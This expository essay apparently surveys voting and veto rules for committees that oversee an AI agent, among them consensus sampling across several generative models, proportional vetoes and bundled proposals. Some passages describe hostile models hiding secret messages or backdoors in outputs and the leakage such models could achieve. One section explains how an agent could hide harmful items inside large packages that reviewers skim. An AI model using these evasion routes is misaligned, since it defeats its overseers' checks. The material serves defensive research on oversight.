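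Sah and Stiglitz's model also treats every objection to a good project as a mistake. When members have different interests, requiring more than one objection to block an action lets the rest of the committee impose losses on a minority. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) compared voting rules for parties who could each propose corrections to a decision rule they shared. Under a two-thirds rule, an edit that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, both passed in turn, and the shared rule kept switching between them. Unanimity failed too, because a mistaken party blocked the correct fix in 32 of 200 random cases when the data contained errors. The paper resolved the conflicts by letting a veto stand only if an independent tester re-measured the disputed cases.

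Full vetoes prevent this kind of switching, and a low threshold makes it harder. If a series of changes ends where it began, every member who isn't indifferent throughout must lose at some step. With ten members who all care, the series must therefore draw at least ten objections. A threshold of three allows at most two objections per step, so the series needs at least five steps. A threshold of two raises the minimum to ten. The same minimums apply to a series that leaves every member worse off. Some committees that tolerate objections can permit such a series in as few as three steps.

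### Objecting with probabilities

The members in these examples answer yes or no. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, by Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, uses generative models as members and counts it as an objection when a model gives an answer a low probability. It addresses harms that no reviewer can find in the finished answer, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a deliberate weakness buried in a long program. But the model that hid the message is usually much more likely than the others to produce that exact image.

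The procedure takes *k* models, the number *s* of them that the user assumes are safe, and a limit *R* on the number of tries. The user doesn't need to know which models are safe.

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to give exactly this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these figures divided by the average of all *k*.
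4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

Suppose *s* is 2 and an answer has probabilities of 1%, 2% and 9% under three models. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 1.5% and the average of all three is 4%, so the procedure accepts the answer with probability 1.5/4, or 37.5%. If the probabilities are 0%, 0% and 50%, it never accepts the answer.

By the main theorem, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In a single round, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the average of the probabilities that all *k* models give it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the *s* lowest probabilities. The *s* safest models cannot have a lower average for that answer, because no group of *s* models can. Summing over all unsafe answers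 shows that one round is no riskier than taking an answer from one of the *s* safest models at random, and *R* rounds are at most *R* times as risky.

If two of the three models each give an unsafe answer one time in a million and *R* is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is always unsafe. The theorem holds for every definition of "unsafe" at once, so nobody has to write one down.

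The number *s* is an objection threshold. An answer is impossible only if at least *s* models give it zero probability, since otherwise the average of the *s* lowest probabilities is positive. A low but positive probability acts as a partial objection, which makes acceptance less likely. With *s* = 1, every model has a full veto and the guarantee needs only one safe model. With *s* = *k*, the procedure accepts the first answer it draws from a random model. Raising *s* lets more answers through, but more models have to be safe for the guarantee to be of much use.

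The rule blocks brilliant answers along with dangerous ones, because an idea that only one model would have had looks the same as a hidden attack. The paper accepts this loss because the only model able to produce a brilliant answer may also be the malicious one.

### How often the models agree

A single round yields an accepted answer with probability *Z*, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of each answer's *s* lowest probabilities. The procedure abstains when all *R* rounds fail, so its abstention rate is exactly (1 − *Z*)ᴿ.

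With *s* = 1, *Z* is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any model gives each answer. This sum measures the overlap of all *k* models, which is one if they are identical and zero if no answer is possible for all of them. A new model can reduce the lowest probability for an answer but never raise it, so the overlap can only fall as *k* grows. The overlap thus corresponds to a permitted set that shrinks with each new veto. The same holds for any larger fixed *s*, because a new model can never raise the average of the *s* lowest probabilities.

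The paper's limit on abstention applies only when most of the models are safe. Take three models with *s* = 2, where the two safe models overlap by 0.2. For any answer, the two lowest probabilities must include at least one from a safe model, so the higher of the two is at least as high as the lower of the safe models' probabilities. The average of the two lowest is at least half of that lower safe probability, so *Z* is at least half the overlap, or 0.1. The procedure therefore abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ.

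With one round, the method may abstain 90% of the time. Reducing abstention to 1% takes 44 rounds, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01, and this raises the limit on risk 44-fold. If the two safest models have an average risk of one in a million, the limit for 44 rounds is 44 in a million.

The real increase in risk is smaller, because the procedure stops at the first accepted answer, so the risk cannot keep growing in proportion to *R*. The paper gives the exact worst-case factor as (1 − (1 − *Z*)ᴿ)/*Z*. With *Z* at 0.1 and 44 rounds, that is 9.9, and more rounds cannot raise it above 10. The factor of 44 is still useful because it holds whether or not anyone knows how much the models overlap. The paper also proves that no other procedure can abstain less without a higher worst-case factor, or lower that factor without abstaining more.

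A limit on *R* also restricts how much information a hostile model can hide in an answer. The model can influence which of up to *R* drafts the procedure returns, or whether it returns any, so there are at most *R* + 1 possible outcomes. One answer can therefore leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits, or about 5.5 bits for 44 rounds. This bound applies to each answer separately, so a long conversation could leak much more.

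A larger committee needs more than a bare majority of safe models to keep *Z* from becoming very small. Suppose the safe models are all identical and the unsafe ones give zero probability to everything the safe ones write. If 51 of 101 models are safe and *s* is 51, the 51 lowest probabilities for any output the safe models write include 50 zeros, so *Z* is only 1/51. If 66 of 99 are safe and *s* is 66, *Z* is one half.

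### Long answers and small overlaps

The main practical obstacle is that even harmless models may hardly overlap. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* warns that the overlap may shrink exponentially as the answer gets longer, and cites earlier experiments that found very little overlap between language models.

Small differences in style are enough to cause this. Suppose two models write equally good texts and agree on everything that matters, but wherever two phrasings are possible, one model picks the first 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. For a single choice, they overlap by 80%. For a text with 100 such choices, the overlap is 4.4%, and for one with 500, it is about six in a million. With *s* = 1, reducing abstention to 1% for the 500-choice text would take about 730,000 rounds.

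Real models may do better than this example because their choices depend on what they have already written. A model that rarely uses a punctuation style may still continue in it once the text has begun that way. Answers also overlap much more when they are short or tightly specified, such as yes or no or one of the software agent's six actions, because style makes little difference to them. For longer answers, the paper suggests training models to stay close to a common reference, or letting a small trusted model write the answer with hints from larger ones.

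Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by a constant and cap the result at one. Multiplying by eight makes abstention much rarer but the limit on risk eight times looser. This could be reasonable if an attacker doesn't know the safe models' probabilities and so cannot exploit the looser limit.

The paper tested the procedure on images. Two sources were ordinary runs of one image model, and a third used the same model to hide a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. With *s* = 2, consensus sampling returned no such pictures in 30 attempts at each setting from one to four rounds. It abstained in 37% of attempts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. Thirty attempts are too few to exclude a failure rate of several per cent. The two ordinary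 sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely, which separately trained models would not do.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that abstention makes consensus sampling impractical, because a model that people use for medicine or programming has to answer. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, begins with the same *R* rounds but keeps every rejected draft. If all the rounds fail, it shortlists up to *s* drafts that came closest to acceptance. It then drops each draft's *s* lowest probabilities, adds up the rest and returns the draft with the highest total. This is meant to stop unsafe models from blocking a good answer by giving it a very low probability.

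The researchers tested both methods in simulations. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of three real language models and altered those probabilities to create unsafe models. They counted an answer as safe if it came from a safe model. The table averages results across three conditions: fewer than half the models unsafe, half unsafe, and unsafe models working together.

| Result | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
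|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 12.6% | 77.4% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 11.7% | 22.6% |
| No answer | 75.8% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues report a fivefold increase in the rate of safe answers. But the share of requests answered by an unsafe model also nearly doubled, rising from 16% to 32% when unsafe models worked together. The new method does look better per answer, since 77% of its answers came from safe models, compared with 52% for consensus sampling. Which comparison matters depends on what happens after an abstention. If a human takes over, as in the referral designs, three quarters of the requests would go to the human, and consensus sampling's lower rate of unsafe answers would be a real advantage. If the user gets no answer, the new method is more useful.

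The claim of provable safety is weaker than it looks. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* limits the risk to *R* times the safe models' average risk plus an extra term,

(1 − *Z*)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final choice among rejected drafts is unsafe. The proof treats this term as negligible when *R* is large. Yet (1 − *Z*)ᴿ is exactly the rate at which consensus sampling would have abstained. If it is negligible, the original procedure almost always answers and hardly needs replacing. If it is large, as in simulations where consensus sampling abstained three quarters of the time, the extra term can be large too.

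A small example shows how the final choice can go wrong. Suppose two of three models are safe but never write the same answer, as may almost be true of long texts, while the third always writes the same unsafe answer. With *s* = 2, consensus sampling always abstains, because every draft has zero probability under at least two models. With two rounds, Reliable Consensus Sampling puts both drafts on its shortlist and returns the one with the highest single probability. The unsafe answer has a probability of 100% under the model that writes it, so it is returned whenever it is on the shortlist, which happens with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. An answer from a randomly chosen model would be unsafe only a third of the time.

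A better way of choosing among the rejected drafts could avoid this failure, but no method can restore the full guarantee. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that any procedure that never abstains has a worst-case risk factor of at least 1/*Z*. If *Z* is one in a million, the best possible guarantee for such a procedure is that its risk is at most a million times the average risk of the safest models. The safety claim therefore holds without abstention only when the models overlap substantially.

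Cui and colleagues also propose learning from past mistakes. If someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, then for similar tasks the system stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe, though the method can only help after somebody has noticed the harm. Another variant tosses a coin after *R* rejections and either abstains or picks one of the rejected drafts. This halves the extra term in the risk compared with always answering, and halves the abstention rate compared with consensus sampling.

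## Giving each member a fixed share of the options to veto

A committee can ensure that its vetoes never eliminate every option by limiting how many each member may cast. If three members may each veto two options from a list of seven, at least one option always remains. The economist Hervé Moulin extended this idea to groups in *The proportional veto principle* (1981). Under his rule, a group with a given share of the votes can veto roughly the same share of the options.

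A group of *k* members can veto a number of options equal to the largest whole number below *km*/*n*, where *n* is the size of the committee and *m* is the number of options. With three members and seven options, one member can veto two options, a pair can veto four and the whole committee can veto six.

### Striking out the worst options

The overnight software job has seven options, counting changing nothing. Suppose the agent has time for only one, and the members take turns striking out the remaining option they like least.

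| Turn | Member | Option struck out | Member's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programmer | Change nothing | 0 |
| 2 | Colleague | Delete the old branches | −8 |
| 3 | Security officer | Release without the safety check | −9 |
| 4 | Programmer | Correct the documentation | +1 |
| 5 | Colleague | Reformat every file | −1 |
| 6 | Security officer | Install the testing library | −1 |

The agent fixes the failing test because it is the only option left. The economist Dennis Mueller proposed this procedure, *voting by veto*, in 1978. In his version, each member makes one proposal and then strikes out one option from a list of the proposals and the status quo, so nobody ends up with their worst outcome.

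The baseline, doing nothing, has no special protection here, and the programmer strikes it out on the first turn. Under full vetoes, it would always have remained available.

The result can also depend on the order of turns. If the security officer uses both strikes first, they remove the unchecked release and the deletion. The colleague then strikes out the reformatting and doing nothing. The programmer strikes out the documentation and has to choose between the test and the library, which the programmer scores equally. The programmer may then choose the library, even though the officer objects to it. In the original order, the colleague struck out the deletion, so the officer didn't need to use a strike on it.

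Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, remove the effect of taking turns with a method they call *veto by consumption*. All members start eating their least favourite option at the same time and at the same speed, and each moves on to their next worst when it is gone. The last option to disappear wins. In the software job, the members finish three different options, then three more, and then all start on the failing test, which wins.

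### The proportional veto core

The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no group of members can block. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) gives a test for blocking. Whether a group blocks an option *a* depends on the set containing *a* and every option that at least one group member ranks below *a*. The group blocks *a* if this set's share of the options is smaller than the group's share of the members, because the group could then veto the whole set and leave only options that all its members prefer to *a*.

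In the software job, each member alone blocks their two worst options, which removes everything except the failing test and the testing library. The programmer and the officer come closest to blocking the library, but their collection includes at least five of the seven options, or 71%, and they would need less than 67%. So the core contains the test and the library.

Moulin proved that the core is never empty. One way to see this is to give every option *n* tokens and every member *m* strikes, so there are as many strikes as tokens. Members take turns, and each strike removes a token from the member's least favourite option that still has any. Let *a* be the last option to run out.

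Suppose a group of *k* members blocks *a*, and its collection contains *c* options. Then *c*/*m* < *k*/*n*, so *cn* < *km*. While *a* is still on the list, nobody in the group strikes an option they like better than *a*, so all *km* of their strikes fall on the collection. This is impossible because the collection has only *cn* tokens, so no group blocks *a*.

Moulin also showed that any other scheme that bases a group's veto power only on its size and always leaves at least one option must leave every option in the core. If members had more veto power, they would sometimes block every option.

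A large committee has too many groups to check one by one, since 100 members form more than 10³⁰ groups. Ianovski and Kondratev found a much faster method, which turns the check into finding the largest possible flow through a network.

They also measured the core's size on random rankings. With three members and seven options, it contained 28% of the options on average, or about two, as in the software job. With three members and 200 options, it contained 6%. When the list of options is fixed and the committee is very large, the core contains half the options on average, because an option survives if fewer than *n*/*m* members rank it last, which happens about half the time. Adding members therefore doesn't eliminate all the options, whereas with full vetoes a committee of twenty would almost never approve any alternative to a typical baseline.

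Adding a member can even enlarge the set of surviving options. In one of Ianovski and Kondratev's examples, the core contains one of five options when there are four members, but four of the five after another member joins. This happens because each of the four members, acting alone, could veto one option, but none of the five can. The same rounding produces a jump in large committees. With 100 members, the core contains 73% of the options on average when there are 100 options, but 37% when there are 101.

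### Endless options

An agent that writes text or code has no short list of options for members to veto. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) extends the core to this case by defining a set's share of the options as the probability that a random draw from a fixed distribution falls in the set. The distribution could be the answers a language model gives to a certain prompt.

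A group with a share *x* of the members blocks an option if they all prefer a set of other options whose total probability is more than 1 − *x* + ε. Here ε is a share of the options, not a member's tolerance for losses. A larger ε makes blocking harder.

Some margin is necessary because the core can be empty without it. Suppose the options are the whole numbers, each half as likely as the one before, and every member prefers larger numbers. For any number, all the members prefer the next one, so together they block every number.

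The *n* members take turns, each striking out a share (1 − ε)/*n* of the original options, choosing the ones they like least from those left. Together they remove a share 1 − ε, so when ε is positive, at least a share ε always survives. With three members and ε at 1%, for example, each strikes out 33% of the options.

The proof that nobody can block the survivors follows the token argument. If *k* members block a survivor *a*, the options that at least one of them ranks at or below *a* have a total probability of less than *k*/*n* − ε. All their strikes fell on these options, because *a* was available throughout. But their strikes removed a total probability of *k*(1 − ε)/*n*, which is at least *k*/*n* − ε and therefore more than these options had.

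A fairly small sample is therefore likely to contain an acceptable option. Thirty random draws give at least a 95% chance of including one when ε is 10%, and 300 draws do when ε is 1%. Identifying an acceptable option takes many more draws. Chooi and colleagues' algorithm draws a sample, then repeatedly picks a random committee member and removes that member's least favourite of the remaining options, until one is left. To guarantee at least a 95% chance that this last option is acceptable, their formula requires about 10,800 options and as many questions to members when ε is 10%, and about 1.5 million of each when ε is 1%. These numbers don't depend on the size of the committee.

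No algorithm can improve on this 1/ε² growth in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. Suppose there are only two options, half the members prefer each, and one option has a probability slightly above 50% + ε. Only the more common option is in the core. Identifying it is like finding which way a coin is slightly biased, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. The same argument sets a minimum number of questions when the options are equally common but slightly more than half the members prefer one of them.

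Nobody can pick the worst of 10,800 statements, so the researchers also consider questions that compare only two options. Finding every least favourite this way would take about 58 million comparisons in total at ε = 10%.

### Statements on divisive topics

In practice, much smaller samples worked well. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with varied backgrounds, write a statement for each on a political topic, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They gave each voting rule only 20 random people and 20 random statements. They then calculated the smallest ε at which the chosen statement was in the core for all 100 people and statements, with zero being the best possible result. They repeated this 40 times for each of six topics.

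| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Range of averages over six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08% | 0–0.14% |
| Borda count (points for each rank) | 0.75% | 0.05–0.75% |
| Schulze rule (based on majorities between pairs) | 1.1% | 0.3–1.1% |
| Instant run-off | 2.0% | 0.5–2.3% |
| Most first places | 8.7% | 1.3–8.7% |
| Random choice | 6.1% | 0.7–6.1% |
| New statement by a model that saw only the topic | 1.0% | 0.5–2.0% |
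| New statement by a model that saw descriptions of the 20 people | 0.3% | 0.3–1.1% |

Veto by consumption was bound to do well on this measure, since it always picks from the core of the sample. The more informative result is how well a fifth of the people and statements represented the rest. Picking the statement that most often ranked first did worse than choosing at random on every topic, because a few people's favourite can be unacceptable to many others.

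The language model's own statements did well only for a mixed population. When all the people were conservatives and the topic was abortion, the model that saw only the topic scored 28%, compared with 18% for a random choice and 0.13% for veto by consumption. Giving the model descriptions of the people reduced its score to 11%. Simulated people may agree or disagree in more regular ways than real people, but the standard voting rules ranked in the same order on real election data.

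### Dividing up an agent's policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, apply the proportional veto to an agent's policy, meaning its whole way of behaving. They describe a policy by how often, in the long run, the agent is in each situation and takes each action there. These frequencies must add up to one, and the agent must enter each situation as often as it leaves it. The lists of frequencies that meet these conditions form a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, called the *occupancy polytope*. Each point in it describes a policy, and they measure the size of a set of policies by its volume.

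A member's average reward from a policy is found by multiplying each frequency by the member's reward for that action in that situation, then adding the results. The policies that give a member less than a certain reward therefore lie on one side of a flat cut. In the sequential algorithm, each member in turn slides such a cut through the solid until it removes the member's worst 1/*n* of the original volume, or very slightly less. The agent then follows the remaining policy with the highest total reward. Multiplying a member's rewards by ten doesn't move that member's cut, so members' rewards don't need a common scale for the vetoes, but they do for the final choice by total reward.

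Suppose that every night the agent does one of three tasks, and each of three members cares only about their own task. The possible policies, each a way of dividing the nights among the tasks, form a triangle. The first member vetoes the third of the triangle where their task gets less than 18% of the nights. The second vetoes another third of the triangle, where their task gets less than 24%. The third then vetoes practically everything except their favourite remaining policy, which gives their task 58%. The order of turns matters here too, because going last is a large advantage.

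An equal split of the nights would be better than 56% of all policies for every member. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many members there are, some policy is at least as good for each of them as 1/*e*, or about 37%, of all policies. The solid's centre of gravity is such a policy, because Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through this point leaves at least 1/*e* of the volume on each side. There is no such guarantee for a list of separate options, since 100 members might each rank a different one of 100 options last.

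The centre of gravity does not depend on what the members want, so the researchers also search for the policy that gives the least satisfied member the highest such percentage. They call this the *max-quantile* rule. They tested it on a simulated agent that could inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. Members cared about different warehouses and expressed their losses on different scales. The table gives averages over ten runs, with each member's reward rescaled from 0 to 1.

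| Rule | Inequality, 5 members | Typical reward, 5 members | Inequality, 10 members | Typical reward, 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best result for the worst-off member | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The Gini index measures inequality and is zero when all members do equally well. The typical reward is the geometric mean. With five members, each caring about one warehouse, maximising the total reward almost ignored the member whose rewards had the smallest scale. The rules based on volume avoided this. The researchers did not test the sequential veto algorithm, so the results are evidence for measuring preferences by volume, not for the veto itself.

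Because members rank policies by average reward, this method can permit policies that risk rare disasters, as can tolerating small average losses. For example, a policy that skips the safety check one night in ten may still rank above a large share of all policies.

### When a member's share is too small

The most serious objection to rationing is that each member's share shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members, whatever is at stake. Suppose three of seven options would be catastrophic for the security officer, but the programmer and the colleague slightly prefer them to the other four. The officer strikes out two of the catastrophic options. The programmer and the colleague strike out all four harmless ones, and the agent carries out the remaining catastrophic option. With twenty members, this can happen as soon as more than 5% of a long list is catastrophic for one member.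 Full vetoes would have prevented the catastrophe if the baseline was harmless.

Unequal shares can help. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a general version of the core in which each member's veto power and each option's weight can be set freely, and at least one option still always survives. With half the veto power, the officer could strike out all three catastrophes, but the programmer and the colleague would then have a quarter each, enough for only one strike. Somebody also has to know in advance which member will need the larger share.

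Protecting minorities can leave everybody else worse off. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, measure how bad an option is for a member by the distance between them in a shared space. With *m* options, the total distance from members to an option in the proportional veto core can be up to 2*m* − 1 times the lowest possible, or 13 times with seven options. The best rule that uses only members' rankings and no randomness guarantees a total of at most three times the lowest possible.

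Their own method covers the range in between. Each member gives one point to each of their *k* favourite options, then uses *k* strikes, each removing a point from their least favourite option left. The factor is three when *k* is one and seven when *k* is three. As *k* rises, smaller groups can keep out the options they all rank at the bottom.

For every *k*, the worst-off member's cost is at most three times the lowest achievable. This bound depends on costs being distances, and it seems to rule out the officer's catastrophe only under that assumption. If one option is very far from the officer and another is close, anyone who prefers the distant option must be quite far from the close one. The model therefore excludes cases in which some members gain only a little from an option that is disastrous for another.

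### Who writes the list

A member's protection also depends on how the committee counts options. If the list of seven had contained only two catastrophes, the officer could have struck out both. An agent could then defeat the officer's veto by replacing a harmless option with another version of a catastrophe, because the officer could not strike out three. Adding three copies of a harmless option to the list with three catastrophes would bring it to ten options and give the officer enough strikes to remove all three catastrophes.

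The occupancy polytope has the same weakness. Suppose an agent chooses between tasks A and B, and one of two members wants only A. That member can veto half of the polytope's volume, removing every policy that spends less than 50% of the time on A. If the designers list B as two separate actions that do the same thing, vetoing half of the volume removes only the policies that spend less than 29% of the time on A.

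When the options are endless, each member can veto a fixed share of a probability distribution over them instead of a share of a list. Chooi and colleagues describe a model that usually writes neutral summaries but insults a minority 1% of the time. If the minority makes up 5% of the members and ε is small, it can block the insults. It could not if 10% of the summaries were insults, and if everyone else slightly preferred the insults, only insults would remain in the core. Chooi and colleagues therefore say the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the members, and suggest using a model without political fine-tuning, or drawing a random member and having a model write from that person's perspective.

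They also suggest assigning more probability to options that give members more utility. A larger group is then needed to block an option that greatly benefits the committee. But this requires putting members' utilities on one scale, which the proportional veto otherwise avoids.

The agent may carry out several actions instead of one. In *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) extend the core to packages of a fixed size, such as ten binding guidelines or a set of funding cuts. A suitable package always exists, and the committee can build one by choosing an option from the ordinary core, removing it from the list and repeating. In the software job, once the committee has chosen the failing test, the core of the remaining six options contains the documentation, the reformatting and the library, all useful. Checking whether a given package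 qualifies is much harder and probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Members who only accept or reject

Many reviewers only accept or reject an action and don't rank the alternatives. If rankings are invented for them, the committee can choose an option that nobody accepts. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three members and four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first member accepts *b* and *c*, the second accepts *b* and *d*, and the third accepts *c* and *d*. If each invented ranking puts *a* third, each member vetoes the other option they reject, and only *a* is left.

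Halpern and colleagues instead give each member *m* penalty points to divide equally among the options they reject. The option with the fewest points wins. If there are seven options, a member who rejects only one gives it all seven points, while a member who rejects all seven gives each one point.

This rule limits how many flexible members the committee can overrule. The members hand out at most *nm* points, so the average per option is at most *n*, and the winner has no more than that. A member who accepts at least a share *s* of the options gives each rejected option at least 1/(1 − *s*) points, so at most (1 − *s*)*n* such members can have rejected the winner. On a committee of 100 who each accept 95% of the options, no more than five can object to the winner, however their objections overlap. No rule can guarantee a lower share in general. Choosing the option that the most members accept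 can overrule up to 1/(1 + *s*) of the committee, or 51% at the same *s*, if the other members are less flexible.

An option that nobody rejects has no penalty points, so it wins or ties with other such options. If the software committee's members reject whatever they score below zero, the winners are fixing the test, correcting the documentation and changing nothing, the same options that full vetoes would leave. An option that someone rejects can win only when every option has been rejected by at least one member. That never happens if the list includes a baseline that all members accept, so rationing vetoes this way makes a difference only when some member finds doing nothing unacceptable.

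## Letting members trade instead of block

Members can also give up some of their vetoes in exchange for something they want more. With full vetoes, the agent in the overnight software job can work only on the failing test and the documentation. The four useful actions together would give the programmer 11 points, the colleague 5 and the security officer 0. If the agent offers all four as a package, no member has a reason to object, because none of them loses points. The project then also gets the reformatting and the testing library, which the committee would block if they were proposed separately.

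The officer would still prefer only the test and the documentation, which are worth one point, so the deal works only if the officer cannot accept those two and block the rest.

### A contract about pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a committee with full vetoes misses gains that its own members want. Wentworth had earlier denied this. In their example, John and David share a plain cheese pizza and receive three random offers to swap it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

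The last two columns of the table assume that each offer is equally likely to be any of the four other toppings.

| Pizza | John's score | David's score | Final pizza with vetoes | Final pizza with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | Never | Never |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4 times in 64 | 1 time in 64 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14 times in 64 | 17 times in 64 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9 times in 64 | 9 times in 64 |
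| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 times in 64 | 37 times in 64 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers arrive, they could agree that John will allow the first swap and David the second. They could then swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and that for pepperoni.

If both gave up these vetoes for certain, they would get anchovy only 7 times in 64 instead of 9. David likes anchovy, so he might feel cheated. If only John gave up his veto, they would get it 13 times. They can keep the average at 9 if John always gives up his veto and they draw lots when they sign, so that David gives up his with probability 2/3. Overall, the only change is then that they get pepperoni instead of mushroom 3 times in 64, and each expects to gain 3/64 of a point.

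Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any committee that prefers *B* to *A* but will not swap either of them for *C*, or *C* for either of them. Allowing swaps from *A* to *C* makes *C* more common, and allowing swaps from *C* to *B* makes it less common. Some pair of probabilities for allowing the two swaps therefore leaves *C* exactly as common as before, while making *B* more common and *A* less common. As long as the committee's preferences have such a gap, its members can gain by signing another contract. The process stops only when a single utility function describes the committee's choices.

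The argument assumes that members agree about which offers are likely. If David expects many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than John does, David will think he is giving up a lot while John thinks the concession is worth little, and there may be no probabilities that suit both. The argument also assumes that members can agree on how to divide the gains, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current offer when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that farsighted members would judge each pizza by what they could later swap it for, in which case the contract would have to cover whole policies instead of single swaps.

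The contract must also be binding. One time in three, David keeps his veto in the draw while John loses his. John's expected score then drops from 3.23 to 3.16, so he would want to back out.

Members may also dislike the bargaining itself. John and David each gain less than 0.05 points from the contract, so their dislike of even a minute of haggling might outweigh the gain. Some members may refuse on principle to settle a matter by lot, especially if it concerns safety.

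A committee that fills all its gaps also loses the protection of its vetoes. With both vetoes gone, John and David rank the pizzas as if they added up their scores. In the software job, the committee would approve all four useful actions and neither harmful one if it added up the scores with equal weights. But if the officer's scores counted for less than 4/9 as much as the others', the committee would approve the unchecked release. The officer's protection would therefore depend on how well the officer had bargained.

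### Packages of proposals

A package can pass even when almost none of its parts would pass alone. Suppose each proposal changes the utility of each of 20 members by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the changes are independent and normally distributed. Each member gains from a given proposal 54% of the time. The probability that all 20 gain from it is 0.54²⁰, or about 4 in a million.

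A package of *K* proposals changes each member's utility by 0.1*K* on average, with a standard deviation of √*K*. The average gain grows faster than the standard deviation, so a big enough package benefits almost everyone.

| Proposals in the package | Average gain, in standard deviations | Chance that one member gains | Chance that all 20 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 54% | 0.0004% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 3.2% |
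| 400 | 2 | 97.7% | 63% |
| 900 | 3 | 99.87% | 97% |

The package size needed grows much more slowly than the committee. To pass half the time, a package needs about 330 proposals with 20 members, 600 with 100 and 1,000 with 1,000. When members vote on each proposal separately, each new member nearly halves the number that pass.

However, packaging works only if every member gains on average. A member who loses an average of 0.1 per proposal would still accept 46% of single proposals, but only 0.13% of packages of 900.

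The proposals also have to be nearly independent. If a member's gains from any two proposals have a correlation of 0.01, the chance that all 20 members accept a package of 900 falls from 97% to about 2%. Making the package larger hardly helps, because the chance can never exceed 3.2%. Such a correlation could easily arise if, for example, all the proposals rely on the same new tool and a member might hate it.

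Whether members' interests are independent matters much less. Each member has a 0.135% chance of losing from the package of 900, so the chance that at least one of the 20 loses is at most 2.7%, no matter how their interests are related.

Finally, members must accept or reject the package as a whole. Each expects to gain 90 points from it. If only one member could strike out unwanted items, that member would expect to gain about 406 points, and the others' average gain would fall to 49. Every member is therefore tempted to ask for this power, but if all 20 had it, an average of only 0.004 proposals would survive and the package would be almost worthless.

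### What a package can hide

A harmful action can pass as part of a package that is good overall. Suppose someone adds an item to the 900 proposals that takes 50 points from one member and doesn't affect the others. That member still expects to gain 40 points from the whole package, and the committee accepts it 89% of the time. The item would certainly fail on its own. An agent that writes its own packages could learn to include such items, and few people would read 900 proposals closely enough to find them.

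A limited right to strike out items prevents this. Suppose each member may remove any item that would lose them more than three points. On average this removes only about 17 of the 900 ordinary proposals, and it always removes the one that would lose a member 50 points. Each member then has a tolerance of three points for single items and a full veto over the package.

This remedy works only if members notice the harm. Packages are also unsuitable when the members are theories that estimate the risk of a disaster, because bundling a dangerous action with hundreds of safe ones does not make it safer.

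### When members hide what they would gain or lose

If a project helps some members and hurts others, the winners could pay the losers to accept it. But the winners then have a reason to understate their gains, and the losers to exaggerate their losses. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) models a group that can go ahead with a project only if everyone agrees. Each person privately knows what the project is worth to them, and these values are independent. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the chance that the group goes ahead with a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows, whatever system of payments it uses. In one example, this happens even though everybody knows that the project is worthwhile.

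*Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* (Ledyard and Palfrey, 1990) gives a short proof for the case where each person's value is either high or low. Suppose a new tool would save each member of a committee either ten hours or two, with equal probability, and setting it up takes four hours of work per member. The average saving is six hours, so the tool is worthwhile for almost any large group. The committee needs a rule for deciding, from members' reports, whether to set up the tool and how much work each member contributes.

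Let *q* be the chance that the project goes ahead if a given member reports a low value, and let *q* + *D* be the chance if that member reports a high one.

1. Members who save two hours will veto any rule that asks them for more than they expect to save, so their average contribution is at most 2*q* hours.
2. Members who save ten hours could pretend to save only two. Being honest raises the chance of the project by *D*, which is worth 10*D* hours to them. The rule can therefore ask them for at most 10*D* hours more than the others.
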